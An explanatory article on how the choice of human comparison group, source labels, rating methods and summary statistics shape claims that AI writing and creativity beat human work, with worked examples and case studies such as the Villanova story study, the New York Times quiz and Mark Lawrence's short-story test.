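# How the Choice of Human Comparison and Source Labels Distort Claims That AI Output Beats Human Work

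## What it means to say that AI output beats human work

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write stories, poems, medical answers and business documents. Researchers usually compare this output with human work by asking people to judge both, and many of these comparisons have favoured the AI. The result depends partly on how good the AI's text is, but also on who wrote the human text, how the researchers chose it, who judged the texts, and what they believed about who or what wrote each one.

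### What one headline leaves open

In August 2026, newspapers carried a syndicated Talker News story headlined *Did a robot write that? Study suggests people prefer AI authors*. The headline leaves out six pieces of information. The study came from Villanova University in the United States, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes how it worked.

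- Which humans wrote the other stories. The people against whose work researchers measure the AI form the comparison class, and the score their work receives is the human baseline. In this study human authors wrote three of the six stories. Researchers disagree about whether a baseline ought to come from amateurs, working professionals or the best in the field.
- How the researchers obtained the work. An author may have written a piece in an hour for a small fee, or published it years earlier. The AI text may be the first that came out or the best of twenty. Here ChatGPT wrote three stories on themes comparable to those of the human ones.
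- Who judged. A rater is whoever judges the outputs, usually a person and sometimes another AI model. An expert rater has training or professional practice in the kind of work at hand; a lay rater has neither. The Villanova researchers recruited 1,682 adults.
- What the raters heard about the source. A source label is a statement to raters that a human or an AI made the work, whether true or false. These readers all received one, and some of the labels were deliberately wrong.
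- What the researchers asked. Their questions concerned the story's quality, how engaging it was and how absorbing the reader found it.
- How they combined the answers. Each participant read a single story, so the comparison runs between the average ratings of different groups of readers.

Journalists use "prefer" as shorthand for a difference between average ratings. No participant in the rating experiment had two stories to choose between, and none expressed a preference for an AI author over a human one.

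How raters' answers are combined can even determine which side wins. In a hypothetical test, five raters each choose between an AI story and a human story in three pairs. The AI story gets three of the five votes in two pairs and none in the third. The AI wins two of the three pairs by majority vote, but gets only six of the fifteen votes overall, or 40%.

### Four different claims

Other outlets drew different conclusions from the Villanova study. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) focused on whether people can detect AI writing, while Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) focused on how entertaining it is, and these claims need different evidence.

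To say that AI work is indistinguishable from human work is to claim that people cannot identify its source. The Villanova researchers tested this claim in two further experiments with 905 participants. Each participant read one human story and one ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the one written by a human. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, so the claim requires a score close to 50%. A very low score would also count against it. If 80% of readers mistook the AI story for the human one, they would be telling the two apart quite well but mislabeling them.

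Whether people prefer AI work is a separate question from whether they can identify it. A reader can strongly prefer one of two texts without knowing which came from a machine, or can recognize the machine's text at once and still enjoy it. *A moral Turing test* (2026) kept the two measurements separate. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models, and both tried to identify the source of each one and recorded whether they agreed with it.

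A claim that AI work is better needs a stated standard, preferably one set before the judging begins, such as the number of factual errors in a medical answer or the points a report earns on a marking scheme. Preference is a poor substitute, because a patient may well prefer the warmer of two letters even when it gives the wrong dose. Headlines often ignore this difference between being preferred and being better. In one online test, readers rated eight short stories, the human ones by the fantasy authors Mark Lawrence, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Robin Hobb. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported only a preference. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* called the result a defeat, though the same article describes the 964 raters as fans of Lawrence. Fans of one author are a narrow group of readers, and a single short story is a small sample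 of what a novelist can do.

That AI work is superhuman is the strongest claim, and people use the word for several different things.

### What "superhuman" requires

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a strict definition in *Position*. Their "Levels of AGI" scale measures progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A system at the Emerging level equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. The Competent, Expert and Exceptional levels require it to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the Superhuman level requires it to outperform all humans.

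An AI that beats the average participant in a study has reached roughly the 50th percentile of whoever took part. In the framework of Morris and colleagues, that earns the rating Competent only if the participants count as skilled, because the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. The framework can define that group broadly. For English writing, it includes everyone who is literate and fluent in English, and a critic ranking AI fiction would hardly accept them all as skilled writers of fiction. The comparison class also shifts within the paper. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". The 90th percentile of skilled adults is a much higher standard, since most people cannot draw well.

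The use of "superhuman" varies even for board games, where the scoring is clear. Morris and colleagues class the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one level lower. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AlphaGo superhuman in its domain. It raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves detailed discussion out of scope, and it uses the median human as its standard for AGI.

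A more cautious approach is to report where the AI ranks within a specified sample of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. This distinguishes beating the sample's median from reaching its 99th percentile or beating its best member. Even beating the best member is weak evidence that the system would beat every human. Burnell and colleagues note that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

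If 3% of all writers are better than a given AI, a random sample of 100 writers has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of including none of them. So if an AI beats all 100 writers in such a sample, probably fewer than 3% of all writers are better than it. In a population of a million writers, that could still be almost 30,000 people.

### Judging without an answer key

A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof. Neither result depends on spectators' taste. Researchers can build refined scales from scores like these. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled. They propose rating each test question by p, the estimated share of the world's population that would answer it correctly,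 and setting its difficulty level at minus the logarithm of p. With base 10, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

The method starts from questions that people get either right or wrong. A short story has no p, because nobody can mark it correct. Formal definitions of superhuman ability have the same problem outside games with a clear winner. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to define a superhuman system as one that outperforms a representative rational player in at least one game and never does worse than that player in any other. Human experts must also not judge the system's strategy to be below average. The paper acknowledges that this condition makes the definition partly subjective.

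Measurements of the quality of stories and poems are almost entirely subjective. Burnell and colleagues call the quality of creative output "highly subjective and domain specific". Different raters may therefore produce a different result for the same texts. Their disagreement is not always error, because two careful readers can want different things from a story.

Much professional work combines parts that can be checked with parts that are a matter of judgment. A medical answer, for example, contains a diagnosis that later tests can confirm and has a tone that only the patient can judge. A single average score hides whether the AI beat humans on diagnosis, tone or both.

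### How researchers set up the comparison

Researchers can have raters score each text separately, often from 1 to 7, or use forced choice, in which raters see a pair of texts and must pick one. The two methods can produce different winners from the same readers. If six of ten readers score an AI story one point higher than a human story, and the other four score it three points lower, the AI story wins a forced choice by six to four. But its average rating is 0.6 points lower than the human story's, because the four readers who preferred the human story did so by a wider margin.

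What the raters know about the source is a separate decision. In a blind test the researchers do not tell them, although raters may still guess. With true labels, raters learn who made each text. That resembles ordinary life, where a book carries an author's name, but it mixes the reaction to the text with the reaction to the name. A crossed-label design separates them by showing human and AI works each under both a human and an AI label. These are invented average ratings from such an experiment:

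| | Labelled as human work | Labelled as AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| AI story | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Reading down either column gives the content effect, the difference between AI and human works under the same label, which is 0.3 points in favour of the AI. Reading across either row gives the label effect, the difference between the two labels on the same work, which is 0.6 points in favour of the human label. An experiment with only true labels would compare 5.1 with 4.8 and show that people prefer human stories by 0.3 points. A blind test would show a preference for AI stories by the same margin, if raters made no guesses about the source. Real tables are seldom this regular, and a label may lower ratings more for one kind of text than for the other.

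The Villanova experiment used crossed labels and had raters score each text separately. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) combined crossed labels with paired comparisons. Its texts were rewritings inspired by Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one anecdote in 99 ways. According to Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities (2025), 556 people and a panel of language models chose which of two texts better captured a given style, rather than which they enjoyed more, and the researchers sometimes swapped the labels. Researchers also use false labels to study medical and emotional advice, where a reader's trust in the adviser may matter as much as the wording.

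### The numbers in the results

The win rate is the share of pairs in which raters choose the AI output. If raters choose the AI text in 54 pairs out of 100, choose the human text in 36 and call 10 a tie, the win rate is 54%. Some researchers drop the ties, which raises the win rate to 60%. Others count each tie as half a win for each side, which gives 59%.

An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. If 80 of 100 raters call the AI text good and 60 of 100 say so of the human text, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, for the AI and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the human. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7, and a value above 1 here favours the AI. The number of raters who liked the AI text is only about 1.3 times the number who liked the human text (80 divided by 60), so readers who mistake the odds ratio for this multiple will overrate the AI's lead.

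A standardised effect size lets researchers compare gaps between AI and human ratings across studies that use different scales. It is usually the AI average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. If AI texts average 5.3, human texts average 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect size is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a random rating of an AI text is higher than a random rating of a human text about 56% of the time.

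A small effect can still be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. With 800 independent ratings on each side, the gap of 0.3 points is four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With 50 on each side, the gap only equals its standard error, although the effect size is 0.2 in both cases.

Kappa measures inter-rater agreement beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Two raters who agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and who each choose the AI text half the time, would agree on 50 pairs by chance, so kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. If each chooses the AI text 80% of the time, they would agree on 68 pairs by chance, and the same 70 agreements give a kappa of only 0.06.

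A win rate means little without a measure of how much the raters agree, such as kappa. If all the raters prefer the AI text in the same 60 of 100 pairs and the human text in the other 40, the win rate is 60% and kappa is 1. If each rater instead picks at random, with a 60% chance of choosing the AI text, the win rate will still be about 60%, but kappa will be about 0.

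## Which humans the AI is compared with

The same AI-generated text can rate above "human level" when researchers compare it with writing by the general public and below it when they compare it with writing by professionals.

### A worked example

Suppose the quality of people's stories follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Professional writers average 1, with the same spread, and an AI's story has a quality of 0.5. The AI's chance of beating a randomly chosen writer from either group is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below (0.5 − the group's average) / the standard deviation. Mathematicians write this share as Φ.

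| Comparison class | Calculation | Chance that the AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | Φ((0.5 − 0) ÷ 1) = Φ(0.5) | 69% |
| One random professional | Φ((0.5 − 1) ÷ 1) = Φ(−0.5) | 31% |
| All of ten random people | Φ(0.5)^10 = 0.6915^10 | 2.5% |

The figure in the last row is the chance of beating one person raised to the tenth power, because the AI has to beat all ten. All three figures describe the same story. A journalist could accurately report that the AI writes better than most people, that most professionals write better than the AI, or that the AI would almost certainly lose a contest against ten members of the public.

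The share of a group that the AI beats depends on the group's spread as well as its average. If the professionals still averaged 1, the AI would beat 16% of them if their standard deviation were 0.5 and 40% if it were 2.

Researchers cannot measure the quality of real stories this neatly. But psychologists have creativity tests that produce scores, and several teams have given these tests to both people and chatbots.

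### Chatbots against 256 people

*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai) on the Alternate Uses Task, a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. The people were native English speakers aged 19 to 40, recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and earned £2 for about 13 minutes. They had 30 seconds for each of four objects: a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Each chatbot took the test 11 times. Six raters scored the ideas for creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing that some came from AI.

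| Raters' scores, averaged over the four objects | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 2.47 | 2.91 |
| Best idea for each object | 3.18 | 3.61 |
| Best idea for each object, top person or session | 4.25 | 4.63 |

In the first row, the chatbots lead the people by 0.44 points, or 0.94 standard deviations of the people's scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, an average chatbot session scored higher than about 83% of the people.

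The title's claim that the best humans still win rests on the results for individual objects. Koivisto and Grassini identified the highest-scoring idea for each of the four objects, both by the raters' scores and by semantic distance, a computer's estimate of how unrelated the idea is to the object. People had six of the eight top scores. Chatbots had the other two, for the box on the raters' scores and for the pencil on semantic distance.

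This is weaker support for the best humans than it seems. A different person could hold the top score for each of the four objects. When the objects are combined (last row of the table), the top chatbot session got higher ratings than the top person, though the top person still led slightly on semantic distance (1.06 against 1.04). There were also 256 people and only 33 sessions, so if people and chatbots had been equally good, a person would still have had the top score about 89% of the time (256 ÷ 289).

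Weak answers pulled the human average down. In 7% of trials, a person's best idea scored below 2, the range for ordinary uses and for confused or missing answers. No chatbot scored that low. Koivisto and Grassini could not rule out poor motivation as a cause, but the chatbots kept their lead when the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring people. In a later retest, *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, more time and new instructions helped people keep up.

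### Above the average, below the top half

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026) had enough participants to compare AI separately with the average person and with the highest scorers. It used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program scores each list by the average semantic distance between its words, so no rater's taste affects the result. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100. The researchers compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, and each model did the task 500 times.

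Several models scored above the average of all 100,000 people, but none exceeded the average of the top half.

The best models can score below the average of the top half of people and still beat more than half of all people. On a bell curve, the average of the top half is 0.80 standard deviations above the overall average, and a score at that point beats 79% of people. The average of the top tenth is 1.75 standard deviations above the overall average. The AI story in the worked example, at 0.5, is below both averages but beats 69% of people. GPT-4 was in a similar position. When the researchers raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, its average rose to 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores.

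The comparison with the top tenth also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected the highest-scoring human lists but averaged all of a model's valid lists. Some of the selected people were probably lucky that day and would score lower on a second attempt.

Even the average person is a moving target. The 100,000 participants had come to the test's own website after hearing about it from the news, social media or other people. The sample had equal numbers of men and women and of five age groups, but four-fifths of it lived in the United States. Other samples have different averages:

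- Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, used 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions, who averaged 80.86. If their scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4's 85.6 would beat about 76% of them.
- The human participants in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024) averaged 76.95. The same 85.6 would beat about 92% of them.

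Scoring may explain part of the difference. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues counted only the first seven valid words in each list, while the other two teams counted more.

The result reversed when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues moved from lists of words to short pieces of writing. They had GPT-4 and two other models write haiku and film synopses, and took human examples from a haiku website and The Movie Database. The human texts scored higher on a measure of how widely a text ranges in meaning. The researchers suggest that these writers were probably more skilled than the public who took the word test. But the task changed along with the humans, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal came from the writers. The models' synopses scored better than the human ones on a second measure, of how little a text repeats itself.

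Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the AI with one person or with many. A single list from GPT-4 was more varied than a typical person's, but GPT-4 often repeated words across lists. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4%. Five hundred people would therefore almost certainly produce a wider range of words than 500 runs of GPT-4 did. An advertising agency that wants one unusual idea and a publisher that wants a hundred different books would draw different conclusions from the same data.

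Larger models do better on this task, but the gains shrink as the models grow. Zhuo and colleagues found this pattern for both word lists and film synopses when they tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used the human average as their reference point, so their results don't show whether the newest models have reached the top half.

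*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the usual comparison of humans with machines oversimplified and uses separate groups of more and less creative people.

### Artists and non-artists

People who score high on a word test are not necessarily professionals. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2026) instead chose people by their training. They recruited 26 non-artists and 27 visual artists, who had to show a portfolio or proof of past or current study for an art degree. Each participant looked at a series of abstract figures, imagined pictures that the figures could become, and drew one of those pictures.

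The AI was Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the participants' drawings to give its pictures a similar style. For "self-guided" pictures, the model received the abstract figure and a basic prompt. For "human-inspired" pictures, the prompt also contained a participant's idea. 255 people rated drawings from a set of 1,000 on five qualities, including originality and vividness, without being told who or what had made them.

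The artists came first, the non-artists second, the human-inspired AI third and the self-guided AI last. On the combined creativity score, the artists led the non-artists by 0.35 and the self-guided AI by 0.83, so the non-artists led the self-guided AI by about 0.48. Both groups of humans therefore beat the AI, but the gap was larger when the comparison was with artists.

The human-inspired pictures came within 0.07 of the non-artists' drawings, a difference that just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Rondini and colleagues describe the two groups as on par. That is too generous to the AI, because a nonsignificant difference is not evidence that the groups are equal, and the non-artists scored significantly higher on originality, aesthetics and curiosity. A person had also supplied the idea for each human-inspired picture, and coming up with ideas was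 much of what the test was supposed to measure.

Rondini and colleagues tested one older image generator because companies do not let outsiders fine-tune and control newer ones in the same way. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence about the image generators of late 2026.

### Three proposed baselines

Researchers who design tests for AI have to decide in advance which people to compare it with. Three proposals from 2026 make very different choices, each suited to a different question.

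| Human baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education | What share of educated adults does the AI outperform? |
| The best of several expert attempts at each task | Can the AI match a strong specialist at this work? |
| The population of the world | How rare is the ability that the AI has shown? |

The first baseline, from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is a wide sample of people that leaves out children and adults with less education. They are left out because the researchers want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain in adulthood and through schooling. The people and the AI must get the same instructions, response format and tools. The result is a profile of the system across ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. A system that falls below the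 human median on any of them is likely to struggle with at least some real tasks.

Burnell and colleagues say that such a profile cannot replace a test of the system in the job it will do. A magazine choosing between an AI and its regular contributors learns little from knowing that the AI writes better than 90% of adults.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the second baseline. It measures how well a person or a model plans machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. The same AI coding assistant wrote and ran the experiments for both people and models, so that programming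 skill would not affect the comparison.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1, it averaged 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). The experts' best attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score (1.15 to 4.37).

Using the best human attempt as the baseline makes it much harder to beat. In the worked example, the AI story beats one professional 31% of the time, but it beats both of two professionals only 9.5% of the time (0.3085²) and all of three 2.9% of the time (0.3085³). TasteVal had an average of three experts per task, and each additional expert could raise the baseline but never lower it. Extra runs didn't raise the models' scores in the same way, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs of each model on each task. Opus 5.5's result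 is therefore stronger evidence than a win over the average expert would be.

The result still depends on 24 people, whose performance varied widely, and on tasks with clear scores and quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method from the models. The computing-time advantage of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these versions. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts never attempted the harder versions, so they might have done worse too.

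The third and most ambitious baseline is the world's population. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate what share of people worldwide would answer each test question correctly. They start with published results from tests such as PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds. They then give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the test-takers, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the whole world.

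To check this method, Romero and colleagues had models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true success rates. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates had a higher correlation with the true rates, about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the TIMSS estimates worse.

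The check also covers only the step from part of a sample to the whole sample. The step from the whole sample to the whole world is much larger, and there are no true figures to test it against.

Romero and colleagues compared their estimates with an existing set of difficulty scales and found that moving up one level reduced the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 17 on the attention scale, but only about 5 on the knowledge scale. An AI that reaches level 4 on both scales has therefore not shown equally rare abilities.

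### Average people or experts

The best argument for an average-person baseline is that it matches the choice most users face. Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding speech would probably otherwise have written it themselves rather than hire a speechwriter, so the useful comparison is with their own writing.

Average people are also easier to define and measure. Other researchers can recruit a new representative sample and check the result, but "expert" has no agreed meaning. The artists in the study by Rondini and colleagues were 25 years old on average and had about six years of practice, and a gallery might not consider them experts. One unusually talented person barely changes the average of 1,000 scores but can easily set a new maximum.

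Most adults have little practice at many of the tasks in these studies. Few write short stories, so an AI that beats them may still write stories that nobody would pay to read. People who buy a novel compare it with other published novels.

Expert baselines suit decisions in which the alternative to the AI is an expert. An employer may want to know whether a model can do its staff's work, which is why OpenAI's GDPval test compares models with experienced professionals. TasteVal uses researchers because forecasts of AI progress depend partly on whether AI can do researchers' work. But experts are expensive, which keeps samples small. Each expert attempt in TasteVal cost an average of $9,123, including computing time, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

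Researchers sometimes choose a human baseline that does not fit their question. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that fears of AI soon replacing creative professionals are premature because the best humans still outscored every model. A word test taken by volunteers is weak support for this. The data did not include occupations, so nobody knows how many of the top scorers do creative work for a living. Employers may also be satisfied with an AI that falls short of the best humans if it is as good as the person they would otherwise hire, or slightly worse and much cheaper.

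Both kinds of baseline usually involve people working without AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers by convention call a problem "solved" when an AI working alone beats a human baseline. They want more tests of people and AI working together, which would show how much a person can gain from the AI. Many professionals now use AI, so an employer may be choosing between an AI alone and a person with an AI. TasteVal cannot show which is better, because its experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

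### Missing details about the humans

Readers can judge a human baseline only if researchers describe it, and many do not. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports on 101 tests of AI models that work with both images and text. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the participants.

A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues examined how far human baselines should be trusted, whichever group they represent. According to Romero and colleagues, the review found small samples, participants chosen because they were easiest to recruit, people and models that had not answered the same questions, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. Choosing experts over average people, or the reverse, fixes none of these problems. For example, a dozen of the researchers' own colleagues don't represent the general public well and may not represent experts well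 either.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers with a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human and AI tests. Those without a human baseline have to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

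## How the human and AI samples were made and chosen

Two teams can recruit the same kind of people and still measure different human baselines if they allow different amounts of writing time or select the stories differently. Most people write a better story in an afternoon than in ten minutes, and a writer's best story is better than that writer's average one. An AI's best text is also better than its average one.

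### Thirty seconds or two minutes

Koivisto and Grassini found that chatbots outscored the average person at thinking up uses for everyday objects, but they gave people 30 seconds per object. A time limit that short may hold people back without affecting a chatbot. Astrid Carolus, Martin Koch and Shuyan Feng of the University of Würzburg tested this in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* (2025).

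The human participants were 100 native English speakers aged 19 to 74. Half took the original test, whose instructions put creative quality above quantity. The other half took a new version, with two minutes per object and instructions that emphasized both. The three chatbots from the earlier study took the original version 11 times each. The same three and Google's Bard took the new version 15 times each, with the same instructions as the people. As before, raters scored the ideas blind and a program measured semantic distance.

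| What the researchers scored | 30 seconds, quality first | Two minutes, quality and quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Average idea, raters' scores | AI higher | AI higher |
| Average idea, semantic distance | AI higher | AI higher |
| Best idea per object, raters' scores | AI higher | No significant difference |
| Best idea per object, semantic distance | AI higher | No significant difference |

The new conditions had no significant effect on the average quality of people's ideas, but they raised the quality of people's best ideas. The chatbots' scores did not change significantly.

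One likely reason is that people with more time produce more ideas, and so have more chances of a good one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and the best of six is 1.27 above it, while the average quality stays the same. This is probably not the whole explanation, because people's best ideas still caught up after Carolus and colleagues adjusted for the number of ideas.

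The time and the instructions changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Only the new version included Bard, which may have lowered the chatbots' scores there. The raters were student assistants with no experience of this kind of scoring, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.48 for the human ideas and 0.30 for the AI ideas. This much disagreement makes a real gap harder to detect, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people and chatbots were equally good.

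A second study tested convergent thinking, the search for a single correct answer. Fifty people and the four chatbots saw three words at a time and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "flake", "mobile" and "cone", the answer is "snow". People had 15 seconds for each of 30 puzzles and solved an average of 13.2. The chatbots averaged 18.0, but their scores varied widely: GPT-4 solved 24.2, GPT-3.5 23.6, Copy.ai 20.4 and Bard only 3.9. Without Bard, the chatbots' average lead would rise from 4.8 puzzles to 9.5.

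The chatbots were significantly better on the medium and hard puzzles but not on the easy ones. Carolus and colleagues suspect that people needed more time for the harder puzzles, though they did not test a longer time limit. The puzzles may also have been in the chatbots' training data.

### Pay, instructions, length and tools

Participants in the first study earned a flat fee of £2.70 for about 12 minutes in the original version and £4.50 for about 18 minutes in the new one. They earned no more for better answers, and Carolus and colleagues say some may have made little effort. A prize for the best ideas might have raised the human baseline. Doctors who answer strangers' questions on a public forum, usually unpaid and between other tasks, are a similarly hurried baseline for medical advice.

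Instructions can also stop people from doing what they do best. In a study of AI trained on famous authors' books, creative writing students had to imitate those authors. In *AI and beauty*, Wageman, an English teacher, objects that people probably write worse in a borrowed style than in their own. If so, the students' texts are a fair baseline for imitation but a low one for writing in general.

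Length limits affect people and chatbots differently. A novelist may struggle to fit a story into 350 words, while a chatbot may have to drop its usual explanations. Carolus and colleagues told the chatbots to use one to three words per idea in the original version of their test. In the new version, they shortened the chatbots' full sentences by hand, without changing the wording, to make them comparable with people's answers.

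A passage from a published novel often reflects months or years of work by several people, while participants in an online study usually work alone. In *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, political scientist John Tures describes trying several openings for his first novel before choosing one with advice from his writing group and his publisher.

### The New York Times quiz

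On March 9, 2026, the New York Times published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson. It had five pairs of short passages, each with one passage by a well-known author and one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Readers picked the one they liked better without being told which was which. About 86,000 people took part, and news reports said 54% preferred the AI. Blockchain News' *NYT blind test finds 54 prefer AI writing over human* traces the figures to Roose's post on X.

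It is unclear whether the 54% is a share of people or of choices. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* treats it as a share of people. The two shares can differ, because someone who picks the AI passage three times out of five counts as one person who prefers AI, even though two of their five choices went to the human passage.

The results for the separate pairs fit both readings. A few days after publication, Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* listed AI shares of 66%, 54%, 69%, 51% and 48%, an average of 57.6%. A later forum post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, gave these figures:

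| Human passage | Share choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

The later average is 51.2%, so 54% could be the AI's share of all choices at some point in between. It could also be the share of readers who picked the AI at least three times. If each reader's five choices were independent, that share would have been about 64% at first and 52% later.

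The later figures depend heavily on the Sagan pair. The AI won that pair, tied the McCarthy pair and lost the other three. Without the Sagan pair, the AI's average would be 47.8% and the human authors would be ahead.

The quiz had 86,000 readers, so it measures their opinion of these five pairs very precisely. It is much weaker evidence about AI and human writing in general, because five pairs is a tiny sample. Even if the pairs had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval around the later average would run from about 41% to 61%.

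The Times had an AI "choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version, according to the instructions quoted by mleddy (2026) in *AI or Humans?*. The human passages were therefore not a random sample. The AI may have favoured passages that make sense on their own and are easy to match with a similar one, over dialogue or scenes that depend on an earlier chapter. The method could also have helped the human side, because famous passages are easy to recognize, and readers who recognize one are not judging blind. mleddy points out that readers of modern American poetry would probably know one of the passages at once.

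The AI passage in every pair was also 7 to 14 words longer than the human one, which had only 50 to 67 words. Nobody has tested whether the difference in length affected the votes.

In the quiz, Times readers split almost evenly between paragraphs by celebrated authors and paragraphs by an AI. That is impressive for the AI, since few human writers could expect to do as well against McCarthy or Mantel. But the result covers only single paragraphs, which are not what any of these authors is famous for.

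### Mark Lawrence's eight stories

Mark Lawrence's online test used complete stories instead of excerpts. He and three other fantasy authors, who have sold about 15 million books between them, wrote one story each, and ChatGPT generated four. The stories were about 350 words long. Readers guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each story and rated it out of five.

AI Central reported 964 raters. Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, counted about 3,000 votes on whether a human or an AI wrote the first story, but only 1,129 on the rating of the last. Different groups of readers therefore rated different stories, and those who reached the end may have liked very short fiction more than those who stopped earlier. This probably favoured neither side much, because the human stories appeared first, second, sixth and eighth.

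The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first. With only four stories on each side, this is weak evidence. If the novelists and ChatGPT were equally good, an AI story would come first half the time. Even the strongest possible result, with all four AI stories ranked above all four human ones, would happen by chance once in 70 tests. The actual result was weaker, because a human story came second. Lawrence did not say whose it was, to spare the other authors embarrassment.

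The human baseline was also unusual because all four authors write long novels, and Lawrence says that very short fiction is not their strength. Their sales show that readers like their books, but not that they are among the best writers of 350-word stories. Several commenters who write or read a lot of very short fiction wanted to see the AI compared with authors who specialize in it.

Lawrence chose the length on the principle that "you test things at breaking point". He expected people to win every time with 20,000-word stories, which he thought would teach him little. In his first test, two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall at very short fiction, though the scores overlapped, so he could see whether AI had improved since.

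Lawrence chose a length at which he already expected the two sides to be close. This is a good way to detect progress, because a comparison that one side was sure to win would show little. But it makes the result a poor guide to fiction in general.

### What short texts hide

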